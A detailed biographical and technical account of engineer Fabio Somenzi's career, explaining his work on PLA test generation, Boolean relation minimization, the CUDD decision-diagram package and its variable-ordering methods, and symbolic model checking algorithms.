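# Fabio Somenzi: career and work, from circuit testing in Turin to formal objectives for reinforcement learning

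## Career, early work on circuits, and the ideas behind it

Fabio Somenzi is an Italian-born engineer and a professor at the University of Colorado Boulder. He works on the design and verification of digital systems, developing algorithms that build circuits and prove them correct. Engineers know him best for CUDD, a software package that stores large Boolean functions as graphs called decision diagrams. Since the early 1990s he has also worked on model checking, in which a program checks every possible behaviour of a system against a stated requirement. More recently he has moved into machine learning, where he and his co-authors turn requirements written in logic into rewards for a learning agent. According to his CU Boulder profile, his group's model checkers have been widely adopted, and programmers of compilers and computer algebra systems have also used the decision-diagram software.

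### From Turin to Boulder

According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Somenzi, 2025), Fabio Somenzi graduated summa cum laude in electronic engineering from the Politecnico di Torino in 1980. His thesis was on automatic test pattern generation for sequential circuits, which uses a program to find inputs that expose manufacturing faults in circuits with memory. He won the D'Ovidio Award as the Politecnico's outstanding graduate for the academic year 1979–1980. After a year in the Italian Army, he joined the chip maker SGS-Thomson Microelectronics at Agrate Brianza, near Milan, where he was responsible for computer aids for digital design from 1982 to 1989. From 1984 to 1987 he also taught digital logic design at the University of Milan as an adjunct professor.

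In 1987 he went to the University of California, Berkeley, as a visiting industrial fellow. From 1988 his publications include work with Robert Brayton of Berkeley, and their subject shifts from testing circuits to synthesising them. He moved to Boulder as an assistant professor in 1989 and became associate professor in 1993 and full professor in 2001. CU Boulder still listed him as a professor in the Department of Electrical, Computer and Energy Engineering in a news item about a study of sudoku and language models. Somenzi and four co-authors had published that study, *Explaining Puzzle Solutions in Natural Language* (Maiya, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025), in July 2025.

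### Finding faults in chips

The first problem Somenzi worked on in industry was how to find a short list of inputs that will reveal manufacturing defects in a chip. He, Silvano Gai, Marco Mezzalama and Paolo Prinetto worked on this for programmable logic arrays, or PLAs. A PLA is a regular grid of wires that computes Boolean functions as sums of products. In one part of the grid, each row forms a product such as x·y ("x and y"). In the other part, each output combines some of the rows with "or", written +. The presence or absence of a transistor where two wires cross determines whether an input is included in a row's product, or a row in an output's sum.

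A missing or surplus transistor at such a crossing is a crosspoint defect. If the row for x·y loses its connection to y, it computes x alone. The input x = 1, y = 0 then reveals the defect, unless another row already sets the same output to 1. One input can expose many defects, so the difficulty is covering them all with few inputs. *PART* (Somenzi, Gai and colleagues, 1984) described a system that listed possible faults from the chip's layout and then sought a very compact test set covering every detectable crosspoint defect. The system split the problem into parts, used heuristics to limit running time and storage, and ended with a simple procedure that ensured the set was minimal. The paper gave Somenzi's address as the central research department of SGS ATES, as the company was then called, so he was doing this work at a firm that had chips to test.

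A fault simulator checks whether a set of tests catches the faults it should. It simulates the circuit with each fault inserted and compares the outputs with those of the fault-free circuit. The obvious method, serial simulation, repeats the whole simulation for every fault. A concurrent simulator runs the fault-free circuit once and keeps, for each faulty version, only the parts where the signals differ. In *Advances in Concurrent Multilevel Simulation* (1987), Gai, Somenzi and Ulrich agreed with the general view that the concurrent method was the most efficient, but argued that it needed several new techniques to handle large circuits described at more than one level of detail.

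The simulator MOZART, which Gai, Montessoro and Somenzi described in *MOZART* (1988), used those techniques. It let a designer describe some parts of a circuit as data moving between registers and others as functions, gates or individual switches. It cut unnecessary activity by evaluating the circuit level by level in two passes, which minimized signal changes and evaluations, and by scheduling simultaneous events in different faulty versions together. A few faults disturb so much of a circuit that their faulty versions grow abnormally large or active, and handling these efficiently could improve performance by several orders of magnitude. Gai, Montessoro and Somenzi also proposed measuring fault simulators more accurately by comparing them with the serial algorithm. SGS-Thomson kept using MOZART after Somenzi had left. In *Mozart-MM*, Benkoski, Besnard and colleagues (1991), including Gai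 but not Somenzi, coupled it to an analog simulator called Eldo.

### Boolean relations

Alongside testing, Somenzi had started working on logic synthesis, which turns a description of what a circuit should compute into an efficient network of gates. His first work in that field was TAU, a "fast heuristic logic minimizer" that he presented with A. Poretta and M. Santomauro in 1984. A logic minimizer looks for the smallest sum of products that computes a given function. For example, it would replace x·y + x·¬y with x (¬ means "not"). A heuristic minimizer is faster but does not guarantee the smallest result.

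If some input to a circuit can never occur, the designer can mark the output for that input as a "don't care", and the minimization program chooses 0 or 1, whichever makes the circuit smaller. Between 1988 and 1990 Brayton and Somenzi worked on a kind of freedom that don't cares can't express. The theory went back to the 1970s, but no one had a good exact way to minimize circuits with it. The following table, from *Robust Window-based Multi-node Technology-Independent Logic Minimization*, a later paper on the same problem, shows a very small example, a circuit with inputs x and y and outputs f and g.

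| Input (x y) | Allowed outputs (f g) |
|---|---|
| 0 0 | 00 |
| 0 1 | 01 |
| 1 0 | 00 or 11 |
| 1 1 | 10 |

For the input 10, the outputs f and g must either both be 0 or both be 1. Don't cares can't express this rule. Each output can be 0 or 1, so each would get a don't care, and a minimizer that treats the outputs separately would pick the simplest function for each, f = x and g = ¬x·y. On the input 10 these give f = 1 and g = 0, which is forbidden. The legal choices are 00, which gives f = x·y and g = ¬x·y and needs two products in all, and 11, which gives f = x and g = x·¬y + ¬x·y and needs three. The minimizer has to decide on both outputs together, so it needs a Boolean relation, a table that lists the acceptable output combinations for every input. Some Boolean relations can be reduced to don't cares. Baneres, Cortadella and Kishinevsky (2009) point out in *A Recursive Paradigm to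 Solve Boolean Relations* that the pair 10 and 11 is a 1 followed by a don't care, whereas no don't care yields the pair 00 and 11.

This kind of freedom arises whenever one block of logic feeds another. Bernasconi (2019), in *Expressing Flexibility in Logic Synthesis by Boolean Relations*, retells an example that she credits to Brayton and Somenzi. An adder sums two numbers from 0 to 3 and passes the result to a comparator, which determines only whether the sum is below 3, is 3 or 4, or is above 4. The adder may therefore output any number in the same group as the true sum. With the best choice of don't cares, the minimal adder takes eight rows of a PLA. The Boolean relation allows an adder with only five. This smaller circuit computes 1 + 1 as 1 and 3 + 3 as 5, but the comparator's output is still correct for all sixteen inputs.

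To find such a circuit, Brayton and Somenzi's *Minimization of Boolean relations* (1989) adapted the classic Quine–McCluskey procedure, which first lists all the prime implicants of a function, the largest products that never produce a forbidden 1, and then picks the simplest selection that covers every required 1. Brayton and Somenzi defined primes for relations and showed how to generate them all. The second step is harder for relations because adding a prime can make a valid selection invalid, which never happens with an ordinary function. In the table above, for example, if one product switches f on for the input 10, another must switch g on as well. Choosing primes under constraints that can require some and rule out others is called binate covering. Brayton and Somenzi solved it by branch and bound, a search that discards whole groups of selections once it is clear that none can beat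 the best found so far.

The method finds a true optimum, but Baneres and colleagues judge that exact methods of this family handle only small and medium-sized relations. They note that Somenzi's papers with B. Lin in 1990 and S.-W. Jeong in 1992 solved larger relations in less memory by storing the constraints as binary decision diagrams. Other researchers gave up exactness. The solver that Baneres and colleagues built first treats the choice between 00 and 11 as if any output were allowed, runs an ordinary minimizer, and splits the relation in two wherever the answer breaks a rule. *Robust Window-based Multi-node Technology-Independent Logic Minimization* used that solver to redesign pairs of gates inside large circuits. Its networks were 15% smaller on average, counted in literals, than those from a recent method based on don't cares. According to the same paper, people had until then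 only conjectured that the approach would help on practical designs. Brayton and Somenzi had identified a real gain, but achieving it on circuits of industrial size took well over a decade and faster approximate solvers.

### A book, nineteen theses and a conference

Somenzi's closest collaborator at Boulder for many years was Gary Hachtel, with whom he co-wrote papers from 1990 to 2006. In 1990 the two and four co-authors presented results on "the interface between formal verification" and test generation. Both tasks involve nearly the same search. To generate a test for a circuit with memory, a program must find a sequence of inputs that drives the circuit into a state where a fault shows, and to verify the circuit it must find out which states are reachable. In 1996 Hachtel and Somenzi published a textbook, *Logic Synthesis and Verification Algorithms*.

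The topics of the doctoral theses that Somenzi supervised changed in the same way. In a document dated February 2025, Somenzi lists nineteen, from 1993 to 2014. H. Cho (1993) applied the analysis of reachable states to test generation and circuit optimization, taking up the topic of Somenzi's own thesis in Turin. R. I. Bahar (1995) worked on timing and low-power circuits. By the time R. P. Bloem (2001) wrote on search techniques and automata, the main topic had become model checking, and it still was when Zyad Hassan finished in 2014. A twentieth student, Mateo Perez, was writing on logic specifications for reinforcement learning at the time of the list. Somenzi's co-authors also changed with the topics. Aaron Bradley co-authored the model-checking papers after 2011, and Ashutosh Trivedi has co-authored nearly all of Somenzi's papers since 2016.

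His service to the field shifted in a similar way, from synthesis to verification. He was an associate editor of the *IEEE Transactions on Computer-Aided Design* from 1994 to 1998. He chaired the program of the International Workshop on Logic Synthesis in 1995 and was the workshop's general chair in 1999. He has served on the program committee of the Computer Aided Verification conference about seventeen times since 1994, and he co-chaired the conference in 2003. He has been coordinating editor of the journal *Formal Methods in System Design* since 2005. He won best-paper awards in 2000 and 2011. He taught Boulder's course on computer-aided verification every autumn from 2019 to 2024.

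### What it means to check a system

The ideas behind that course and most of Somenzi's work after 1990 are easiest to see in a small circuit called an arbiter, which shares one resource, such as a memory bus, between two clients. Client 1 raises a request signal r₁ and holds it until the arbiter raises a grant signal g₁. Client 2 does the same with r₂ and g₂. The arbiter must never grant both requests at once, and it must eventually grant every request.

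The arbiter is a finite-state machine, a system with finitely many states that moves between them in response to inputs. Two states are enough, one for each client that may have priority. If both clients request the bus, the one with priority gets it. After any grant, priority goes to the other client, so a waiting client can be passed over at most once. A simpler design has a single state, in which client 1 always has priority. It also never grants the bus to both clients at once, but if client 1 requests it continuously, client 2 waits forever.

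Simulation is a poor tool for catching that second kind of error. After a million steps without a grant, the grant might still come at the next one. Model checking settles the matter, because it examines all behaviours of the machine, including the infinite ones, and ends with either a proof or a counterexample. For this it needs the requirements in an exact form. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a language for properties of infinite sequences, and it adds operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually", the present moment included) to the usual connectives. In LTL the two requirements on the arbiter become:

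- G ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂): at every moment, it is not the case that both grants are on.
- G (r₁ → F g₁), and likewise for client 2: at every moment, if there is a request, a grant follows sooner or later.

Model checkers commonly translate such formulas into automata. A Büchi automaton is a finite automaton that reads an infinite sequence and accepts it if some run takes accepting transitions infinitely often. The automaton for G (r₂ → F g₂) needs only two states, "nothing owed" and "grant owed". A request without an immediate grant moves it from the first to the second, and a grant moves it back. The accepting transitions are those that end in "nothing owed". The run takes them infinitely often if every request is eventually granted. Otherwise, it eventually stays in "grant owed" and takes only finitely many.

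The words "some run" in the definition matter because a Büchi automaton may have a choice of moves. For example, an automaton for the property F G ¬r₂, "from some point on, client 2 makes no more requests", has to guess when that point has come, and it accepts if one of its guesses is right. No Büchi automaton can recognise this property without such guessing.

To check the arbiter, the program builds an automaton for the opposite of the requirement, "some request by client 2 never gets a grant", and runs it in step with the machine. The combination has finitely many states, so an infinite error must eventually loop. The program searches for a reachable loop that contains an accepting transition. In the single-state design, it finds one in which both clients make requests and client 1 wins every time. The two-state design has no such loop, which proves that every request by client 2 eventually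 gets a grant.

Requirements that a finite automaton of this kind can recognise are called omega-regular objectives, where omega denotes an infinite sequence. Every LTL formula expresses one, but some omega-regular objectives cannot be expressed in LTL. For example, no LTL formula over the grant signal captures "client 1 has the grant at every second clock tick, whatever happens in between", but an automaton can recognise it by tracking whether each tick is odd or even.

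All this works in principle for any finite machine, but it becomes difficult as the machine grows. According to the same CU Boulder profile, deciding whether a system meets its specification is computationally hard. The arbiter is an easy case because it needs only one bit of memory, and each further bit can double the number of states. A circuit with 100 bits has up to 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 10³⁰, which is too many for any program to visit one by one. A program has to work with enormous sets of states as single objects and store each set in far less space than a list of its members would take.

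## CUDD, the decision-diagram package

A program can store a set of states as a Boolean function of the state bits that equals 1 for exactly the states in the set. In a circuit with 100 state bits, the set of states whose first bit is 1 has 2⁹⁹ members, but its function is x₁. A binary decision diagram, or BDD, represents such a function as a graph, which is often small even when the set is very large. CUDD, short for Colorado University Decision Diagram package, is Somenzi's C library for building and combining these graphs. He credits twenty contributors, many of them his students.

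### One function, one graph

A BDD tests the variables one at a time, always in the same order. The simplest way to picture one is to start from a full decision tree. Each node tests a variable and has a "then" arc for the value 1 and an "else" arc for the value 0, and the leaves give the value of the function. For six variables the tree has 63 decision nodes and 64 leaves. Two rules shrink it:

- If two nodes test the same variable and have the same two children, merge them. Equal leaves merge too.
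- If both arcs of a node lead to the same child, the test makes no difference, so remove the node.

A diagram is reduced when neither rule applies any more. Randal Bryant proved in 1986 that, for a fixed order of the variables, every Boolean function has exactly one reduced diagram. For instance, the formulas x·y + x·¬y and x lead to the same diagram. If a program stores each diagram only once, two functions are equal exactly when their diagrams have the same address in memory. Once the program has done the work of building the diagrams for two circuits, it needs only a single comparison to check whether they compute the same function, however large the circuits are.

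The amount of work depends heavily on the variable order. *CUDD* (Capogrosso, Bresolin and Villa, 2021), a set of slides for a University of Verona course, includes a standard exercise on the function x₁·x₂ + x₃·x₄ + x₅·x₆ in two different orders. In the order x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅, x₆, the diagram needs only one node per variable, plus the terminals 0 and 1, for a total of 8 nodes. If x₁ and x₂ are both 1, the function is 1. Otherwise only the other two products matter, whichever of the first two variables was 0.

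In the order x₁, x₃, x₅, x₂, x₄, x₆, the diagram first tests one variable from each product. Each of the eight possible results leaves a different function of the remaining three variables, so the diagram needs a separate node for each function, and 16 nodes in total. With n products, the good order takes 2n + 2 nodes and the bad one takes 2ⁿ⁺¹. For thirty products, that is 62 nodes compared with more than two billion.

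### How CUDD builds its diagrams

No practical package starts from the full tree. CUDD starts from the diagrams of single variables and combines them, and it keeps every diagram reduced along the way. The basic operation, as Somenzi (2023) describes it in the package's manual, is if-then-else. It takes three functions and computes f·g + ¬f·h, which equals g where f is 1 and h where f is 0. Every operation on two functions is a special case. "f and g" is if-then-else of f, g and 0, and "f or g" is if-then-else of f, 1 and g. The usual procedure is recursive:

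1. If the answer is immediate (when f is 1, it is g), return it.
2. If the program has recently solved the same problem, return the stored result.
3. Otherwise take the variable x that comes first in the order among those at the tops of the three diagrams, and solve the problem once for x = 1 and once for x = 0.
4. If the two results are the same, return that result. If not, look for an existing node that tests x and has these two children, and create one only if there is none.
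5. Store the result and return it.

The lookup in step 4 uses the unique table, which consists of one hash table per variable. Because every new node passes through this table, no two nodes can have the same variable and the same children, which keeps each function's diagram unique.

Step 2 uses a second table, the cache, without which the procedure could solve the same subproblem repeatedly. If the cache kept every result, the number of subproblems could not exceed the product of the sizes of the three diagrams. In CUDD, new entries overwrite old ones, so the size of the cache matters. By default, CUDD doubles the cache when more than 30% of lookups succeed, up to a limit that depends on the size of the unique table. Somenzi reasons that a high success rate is a sign of repeated work, and that a larger cache is more likely to preserve the results that took longest to compute. In a sample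 run in the manual, with 198 variables and 836,894 nodes, 39.62% of nearly three million lookups succeeded. He adds that the success rate can be even higher in model checking.

Diagrams share nodes, so a program that has finished with one diagram can't just erase all its nodes. Each node carries a reference count, the number of arcs and outside pointers that lead to it. When the count drops to zero, the node is dead, and CUDD lowers the counts of its children, which may then be dead too. CUDD keeps dead nodes for a while because a later cache lookup may put them back in use, and it reclaims their memory only when there are enough of them. C programmers have to raise and lower the counts of completed diagrams by hand, and forgetting to lower one is among the most common errors. The C++ interface adjusts the counts automatically.

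CUDD also stores a function and its negation as the same graph. A marked arc, called a complement arc, means "take the opposite of what follows". The mark takes no extra memory because nodes start at addresses divisible by 16 or 32, so the last bit of an address is always 0 and CUDD can store the mark there. CUDD can then negate a function of any size by flipping one bit. If any arc could be marked, the same function could have several graphs, because marking both arcs out of a node and the arc into it leaves the function unchanged. CUDD therefore never marks a "then" arc. With complement arcs, CUDD also needs only the terminal 1, so the example above would take 7 and 15 nodes instead of 8 and 16.

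Most of this design is older than CUDD. Karl Brace, Richard Rudell and Bryant published an efficient BDD package in 1990, and in the manual Somenzi refers readers to their paper for the basic ideas. His group's clearest contribution to the technique was in choosing the order of the variables.

### Finding a good order

Sixteen variables have about 21 trillion possible orders. CUDD includes an exact method that avoids trying them one by one. The method uses improvements that Somenzi published with S.-W. Jeong and T.-S. Kim in 1993, but he does not recommend it for more than 16 variables. Larger problems need a heuristic, and the standard one is sifting, which Rudell also introduced in 1993.

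Sifting moves one variable at a time through the order by swapping it with its neighbour. Each swap is fast because it changes only the nodes that test one of those two variables. After trying every position, sifting puts the variable back where the diagram was smallest and moves on to the next variable. The table shows sifting applied to the bad order from the earlier example, starting with x₂. The counts again include both terminals, and the diagrams use no complement arcs.

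| Position of x₂ | Order | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₂, x₁, x₃, x₅, x₄, x₆ | 10 |
| 2 | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₅, x₄, x₆ | 10 |
| 3 | x₁, x₃, x₂, x₅, x₄, x₆ | 12 |
| 4 (start) | x₁, x₃, x₅, x₂, x₄, x₆ | 16 |
| 5 | x₁, x₃, x₅, x₄, x₂, x₆ | 16 |
| 6 | x₁, x₃, x₅, x₄, x₆, x₂ | 16 |

The best place for x₂ is next to x₁. If sifting then moves x₄ next to x₃, the diagram shrinks to the minimum of 8 nodes. On real problems, CUDD shortens the search by limiting how many variables it sifts and by no longer moving a variable in one direction if the diagram grows too much (by more than 20% in the manual's sample run).

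Sifting can get stuck because once x₁ and x₂ are neighbours, moving either away makes the diagram larger, so they stay where they are even if moving them together would make it smaller. Somenzi, Shipra Panda and Bernard Plessier addressed this in 1994 with symmetric sifting. Two variables are symmetric if exchanging their values never changes the function, as with x₁ and x₂ here. When sifting brings two symmetric variables together, CUDD links them and then moves them as a block. In 1995 Panda and Somenzi introduced group sifting, which extends the idea to variables that belong together without being symmetric. Users can also define groups. In model checking, a typical group holds the two variables that represent a bit's present and next values.

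A program can have CUDD reorder the variables automatically whenever the number of nodes passes a threshold. If this happens in the middle of an operation, CUDD abandons the operation and starts it again after reordering. Somenzi advises turning on automatic reordering unless the circuit is small or the user already has a good idea of the order.

### Numbers at the leaves and sparse sets

CUDD handles two kinds of diagram besides BDDs. An algebraic decision diagram, or ADD, has leaves that can carry any values, usually numbers, so it represents a function from bits to numbers. It can therefore store a matrix, with some variables giving the row in binary, others giving the column, and the leaf holding the entry. If the matrix has large blocks of equal entries or large blocks that repeat, the diagram is much smaller than the matrix. Somenzi, Hachtel, R. Iris Bahar and four others presented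 ADDs and their applications at a conference in 1993 and in a journal article in 1997.

One application was finding how often a machine visits each state when its inputs are random. Suppose a one-bit machine moves from state 0 to state 1 with probability ½ and always returns from state 1 to state 0. Its table of transition probabilities has four entries, but the ADD needs only two decision nodes, because both entries for state 0 are ½ and the next state need not be tested there. In the long run the machine spends two thirds of its time in state 0 and one third in state 1. These are its steady-state probabilities, which a further step leaves unchanged (⅔ × ½ + ⅓ × 1 = ⅔). A large machine's table is too big to write out, but a program can do the same arithmetic directly on ADDs. Hachtel, Enrico Macii, Abelardo Pardo and Somenzi published algorithms for this in 1994 and a longer treatment of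 large machines in 1996. The approach depends on repeated values, because if nearly every state has a different probability, the diagram needs nearly as many leaves as there are states.

Shin-ichi Minato introduced the third kind, the zero-suppressed decision diagram (ZDD), in 1993. It replaces the second reduction rule with one that removes any node whose "then" arc leads to 0. A variable missing from a path must therefore be 0, whereas in a BDD it could have either value. Over 100 variables, the function that is 1 only when every variable is 0 takes 100 decision nodes as a BDD and none as a ZDD. The reverse is true for the function that is always 1. ZDDs thus suit sparse sets, which have few members, each with few elements. Logic minimizers can use them to store sets of products, since a product usually involves only a few of the variables.

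### Who uses it, and how it compares

The speed of a BDD package depends on the task. In 1998 Somenzi and seven co-authors published a study of model checking with BDDs. The co-authors included Bryant and the developers of several competing packages, among them Armin Biere (ABCD), Olivier Coudert (TiGeR), Geert Janssen (the Eindhoven package) and Rajeev Ranjan (CAL). They recorded the sequences of BDD operations in model-checking runs and replayed them on each package, which let them compare the packages on the same realistic work. One of the main conclusions was that model checking behaves fundamentally differently from building the BDDs for a circuit's outputs, so results on one kind of task were a poor guide to the other. Sharing their findings also led the developers to make their packages considerably faster.

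CUDD became the usual choice of decision-diagram package. NuSMV, a model checker that Cimatti, Clarke and colleagues built in a joint project of the research institute IRST in Trento and Carnegie Mellon University, uses it, as do the probabilistic model checkers PRISM and Storm. A probabilistic model checker verifies statements such as "the message arrives with probability at least 0.99", so it needs to store large tables of probabilities, which CUDD's ADDs were designed to do. In 2015 van Dijk, Hahn and colleagues, in *A Comparative Study of BDD Packages for Probabilistic Symbolic Model Checking*, called CUDD the default choice of most model checkers of this type. The documentation of *bdd benchmark*, a collection of test programs for comparing packages, describes it as "probably the most popular BDD package of all". The 2015 study found that no package was best throughout on a single processor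 core, but that using several cores brought large gains. Ernst Moritz Hahn, one of its authors, later became a regular co-author of Somenzi's on reinforcement learning.

CUDD is maintained informally. The manual for release 2.7.0 gives an FTP server in Boulder and Somenzi's e-mail address for news of releases. The manual is dated 19 September 2023, but the course in Verona was already using release 3.0.0 in 2021–22, so the date does not show when 2.7.0 came out. Other programmers keep copies of 3.0.0 on GitHub. One copy, *ivmai/cudd*, still lists Somenzi as the contact for feedback, and the newest version of Windows on its list of tested systems is 8.1. Another has diverged from the official version and adds support for a more recent build system. In 2025, researchers were still measuring their own packages against release 3.0.

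Much of the newer work is about memory. CUDD explores diagrams depth first, following pointers to nodes that may lie far apart, so a modern processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Pastva (2023) reported in *Binary decision diagrams on modern hardware* that a layout better suited to the processor's cache gained about as much speed as running on eight cores.

The problem is much worse when the diagrams outgrow main memory and spill onto disk. The package Adiar avoids jumps by processing nodes in sorted order from files. *Symbolic Model Checking in External Memory* (2025) compared it with CUDD 3.0 and other packages on model-checking tasks, with unlimited memory and in conditions chosen to be a worst case for Adiar. A further test restricted memory. On one model, BuDDy, a depth-first package like CUDD, took more than 12 hours with less than 12 GiB. Adiar slowed down by only 23% with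 far less memory than BuDDy needed. That test did not include CUDD, but its similar method gives little reason to expect a much better result.

Other researchers have changed the diagram itself. *XBDD* (2026) extends complement arcs so that an arc can also flip input variables, which lets two functions share one graph if they differ only in whether some inputs are negated. For a family of functions designed to show the effect, the theory predicts linear rather than exponential size. The paper compares the method with CUDD on nine standard circuits, using the same fixed variable order for both and no automatic reordering. This isolates the effect of the new arcs, but it does not show which package would do better in ordinary use, because most CUDD users rely on reordering to keep diagrams small.

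Sentential decision diagrams arrange the variables in a tree instead of a line. Every BDD is also a sentential decision diagram, but according to *Model Checking with Sentential Decision Diagrams*, a well-chosen tree can make the diagram exponentially smaller than a BDD. Finding a good tree is the main obstacle, much as finding a good variable order is for BDDs.

### Functions with no good order

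Reordering helps only if a good order exists, and some functions have none. The best-known example is multiplication. Bryant proved that the middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers has a BDD of exponential size in every order, so no improvement to sifting could make it practical to build for large n. Almost all Boolean functions have only large BDDs, because there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ functions of n variables and far fewer small diagrams. BDDs work in practice because the functions that engineers care about tend to have a regular structure, but no one can be sure in advance that a given circuit's BDD will be small.

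Somenzi worked on ways around the problem from early on. In 1991 he, Jeong, Plessier and Hachtel proposed extended BDDs, which have a more flexible structure but don't guarantee one graph per function, so checking whether two functions are equal takes more than comparing two addresses. In 1996 he and three co-authors presented a method for verifying multipliers module by module, so that no single diagram has to represent the whole product. SAT solvers, which decide whether a Boolean formula can be made true without needing a diagram of the function, later became a more general alternative for model checking.

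## Algorithms for model checking hardware

A model checker that stores sets of states as BDDs still has to compute which states a circuit can reach. This is difficult because the number of states grows rapidly as a circuit gains memory bits, a problem called state explosion. In *Symbolic Model Checking*, Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992) used BDDs to handle systems with more than 10²⁰ states. Somenzi's group at Boulder adopted this approach in the early 1990s and spent much of the next two decades extending it to larger circuits and harder properties.

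### Finding the reachable states

One example is a three-bit counter that counts from 0 to 5 and then returns to 0. Its bits b₂, b₁ and b₀ give the number in binary. The counter should never show 7. If a fault put it in state 6, it would go to 7 and then to 0.

To check the property, the program starts with the set {0} and computes its image, the set of all states the circuit can enter in one step from the current set. It adds the image to the current set and repeats until no new states appear.

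| Images computed | States found | Function | Decision nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ¬b₂·¬b₁·¬b₀ | 3 |
| 1 | 0–1 | ¬b₂·¬b₁ | 2 |
| 2 | 0–2 | ¬b₂·(¬b₁ + ¬b₀) | 3 |
| 3 | 0–3 | ¬b₂ | 1 |
| 4 | 0–4 | ¬b₂ + ¬b₁·¬b₀ | 3 |
| 5 | 0–5 | ¬b₂ + ¬b₁ | 2 |

A sixth image adds no new states, and 7 is not in the set, so the property holds. The last column shows that the diagram does not grow steadily with the number of states, and that an intermediate set can need a larger diagram than the final one. This problem is much worse in real circuits. A search may therefore run out of memory partway through even though the final diagram would have been small.

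Computing the image also takes a lot of time and memory. If S is the current set and T(x, i, y) is true when input i takes the circuit from state x to state y, the image is the set of all y for which some x and i make S(x) ∧ T(x, i, y) true. T is a conjunction of one term per bit. In the counter, the term for the last bit is b₀′ = ¬b₀, where the prime marks the next value. It is often impossible to conjoin all the terms in a single diagram. A program can instead conjoin them one at a time and eliminate each present-state variable as soon as it appears in none of the remaining terms. Or it can split the problem by setting one variable first to 0 and then to 1, computing a smaller image for each value, and taking the union of the two. *To split or to conjoin* (Moon, Kukula and colleagues, 2000) works out when each method is better and combines them in a hybrid, which outperformed both in most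 of the experiments. Somenzi was one of the paper's four authors, and In-Ho Moon was his doctoral student.

Much of this work went into VIS (Verification Interacting with Synthesis), a program that reads a description of a circuit and can model-check it or prepare it for synthesis. Robert Brayton and Alberto Sangiovanni-Vincentelli's groups at Berkeley built it with Hachtel and Somenzi's at Boulder in the mid-1990s, and the University of Texas at Austin joined later. Boulder contributed CUDD, guided search and several algorithms for finding infinite errors. It also hosted the program's website and a collection of benchmark circuits.

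### Guided search

Ordinary reachability analysis follows every possible transition at every step. In 1999, Kavita Ravi and Somenzi proposed letting users give the program hints about which transitions to follow first.

Suppose a circuit contains two three-bit counters, x and y, both starting at 0, and an input selects which of them advances. After five images, an ordinary search has found the states with x + y ≤ 5, and the diagram for this set has to relate the bits of one counter to those of the other. With the hint "advance only x", the search finds all eight values of x with y = 0. With the next hint, "advance only y", each image adds one value of y, combined with every value of x, until the search has found all 64 states. The diagrams stay simple throughout because they never have to relate the two counters.

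The program then lifts the restriction and continues with the full set of transitions. In this example it finds no new states. In general it may find more, but it starts from a large set already found to be reachable. The hints cannot make the answer wrong, because every state found under a hint is reachable and the last stage finds any that the hints left out. If an early stage finds a violation, the program can stop there. Ravi and Somenzi reported savings of orders of magnitude in time and memory, and found that someone who knew the circuit well enough to write simulation tests for it could often think of good hints. The method's main drawback is that it needs someone with that knowledge.

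In *Symbolic guided search for CTL model checking* (2000), Bloem, Ravi and Somenzi extended guided search to computation tree logic (CTL), which describes the branching tree of a system's possible futures. CTL can express, for example, the property "from every reachable state, it is possible to return to the reset state". For some CTL operators, the program starts with all states and deletes those that fail a condition. Restricting the transitions could then delete states that belong in the answer. For these operators, they used hints to obtain sets that are too large, which later stages can safely reduce. They also handled formulas that nest one kind of search inside the other.

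They presented this work at the Design Automation Conference in June 2000, where Somenzi won a best-paper award. The award could be for this work or for the paper on image computation, which appeared at the same conference, because Somenzi lists the award without naming the paper.

### Smaller automata and faster loop detection

When a model checker searches the combination of a circuit and a Büchi automaton for an erroneous loop, an automaton with ten states can multiply the number of states to search by ten, so a smaller automaton can reduce the search. At the Computer Aided Verification conference in 2000, Somenzi and Bloem presented a method that simplifies the formula, translates it into an automaton, and then simplifies the automaton.

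The first stage can, for example, rewrite G F p ∨ G F q, "p happens infinitely often or q happens infinitely often", as G F (p ∨ q). The two formulas are equivalent because if p ∨ q is true infinitely often, at least one of p and q must be true infinitely often. A direct translation of the original formula produces an automaton that guesses at the start which half will hold. An automaton for the rewritten formula needs just one state and takes an accepting transition whenever p or q is true. The last stage finds states that can simulate one another's behaviour and uses these relations to remove states and transitions. Somenzi and Bloem found their method significantly more efficient than earlier ones, both on random formulas and on formulas from the literature.

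Simplification can also make the loop search easier. In 1999 Bloem, Ravi and Somenzi sorted automata into classes and gave each class its own decision procedure. For example, a violation of "never grant both requests at once" happens at a definite moment, so plain reachability is enough to find it. Finding a request that is never granted requires a search for a loop. If the simplified automaton falls into an easier class, the model checker can use a procedure that needs less computation.

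Other researchers soon improved the translation. In *Fast LTL to Büchi Automata Translation* (2001), Gastin and Oddoux first translated formulas into an intermediate type of automaton and simplified at each step. In 2014 Duret-Lutz compared several translators with his own library, Spot, which produced smaller automata but was not always the fastest. Spot's best procedure descends from an algorithm that Couvreur published in 1999, not from Somenzi and Bloem's.

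The loop search depends on finding strongly connected components, which are the largest possible sets of states in which every state can reach every other. Each loop lies within a single component. For a graph stored as a list, Tarjan's algorithm finds the components in linear time, but it visits the states one by one, which is impractical for a BDD-based program. In *Implicit enumeration of strongly connected components and an application to formal verification* (2000), Xie and Beerel used reachability analysis instead. They found the component containing a chosen state by intersecting the states it can reach with those that can reach it. In the worst case, the number of image computations grew with the square of the number of states n.

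Bloem, Gabow and Somenzi (2000), in *An n log n Symbolic Algorithm for Strongly Connected Component Analysis*, reduced this to n log n. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a state v. Search forwards for the states it can reach and backwards for those that can reach it, alternating one step of each.
2. As soon as one search is complete, stop the other, and continue it only inside the completed set. The states that both searches find form the component of v.
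3. Repeat the procedure separately on the rest of the completed set and on the states outside it. No other component can extend across both.

Alternating the steps prevents a long search in one direction when a short one in the other would do. Suppose the algorithm picks the last state in a chain of 1,000 states with no loops. The forward search ends at once, whereas a full backward search would take 999 steps. In general, if the first search ends after k steps, the component and the smaller of the two remaining parts together contain at least k states, so the steps can be assigned to those states. A state is assigned steps once when the algorithm finds its component. Otherwise, it is assigned steps only when it is in the smaller part, which has at most half of the previous states, so this can happen no more than log₂ n times.

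Gentilini, Piazza and Policriti soon improved on this bound in *Computing strongly connected components in a linear number of symbolic steps*, which named the n log n algorithm as the previous best. Their algorithm can require storing about as many sets as there are states, but later researchers achieved a linear number of steps with only logarithmically many sets. *Lower Bounds for Symbolic Computation on Graphs* (2017) proved that no symbolic algorithm can do better than linear in the worst case, even if every state is within a few steps of every other.

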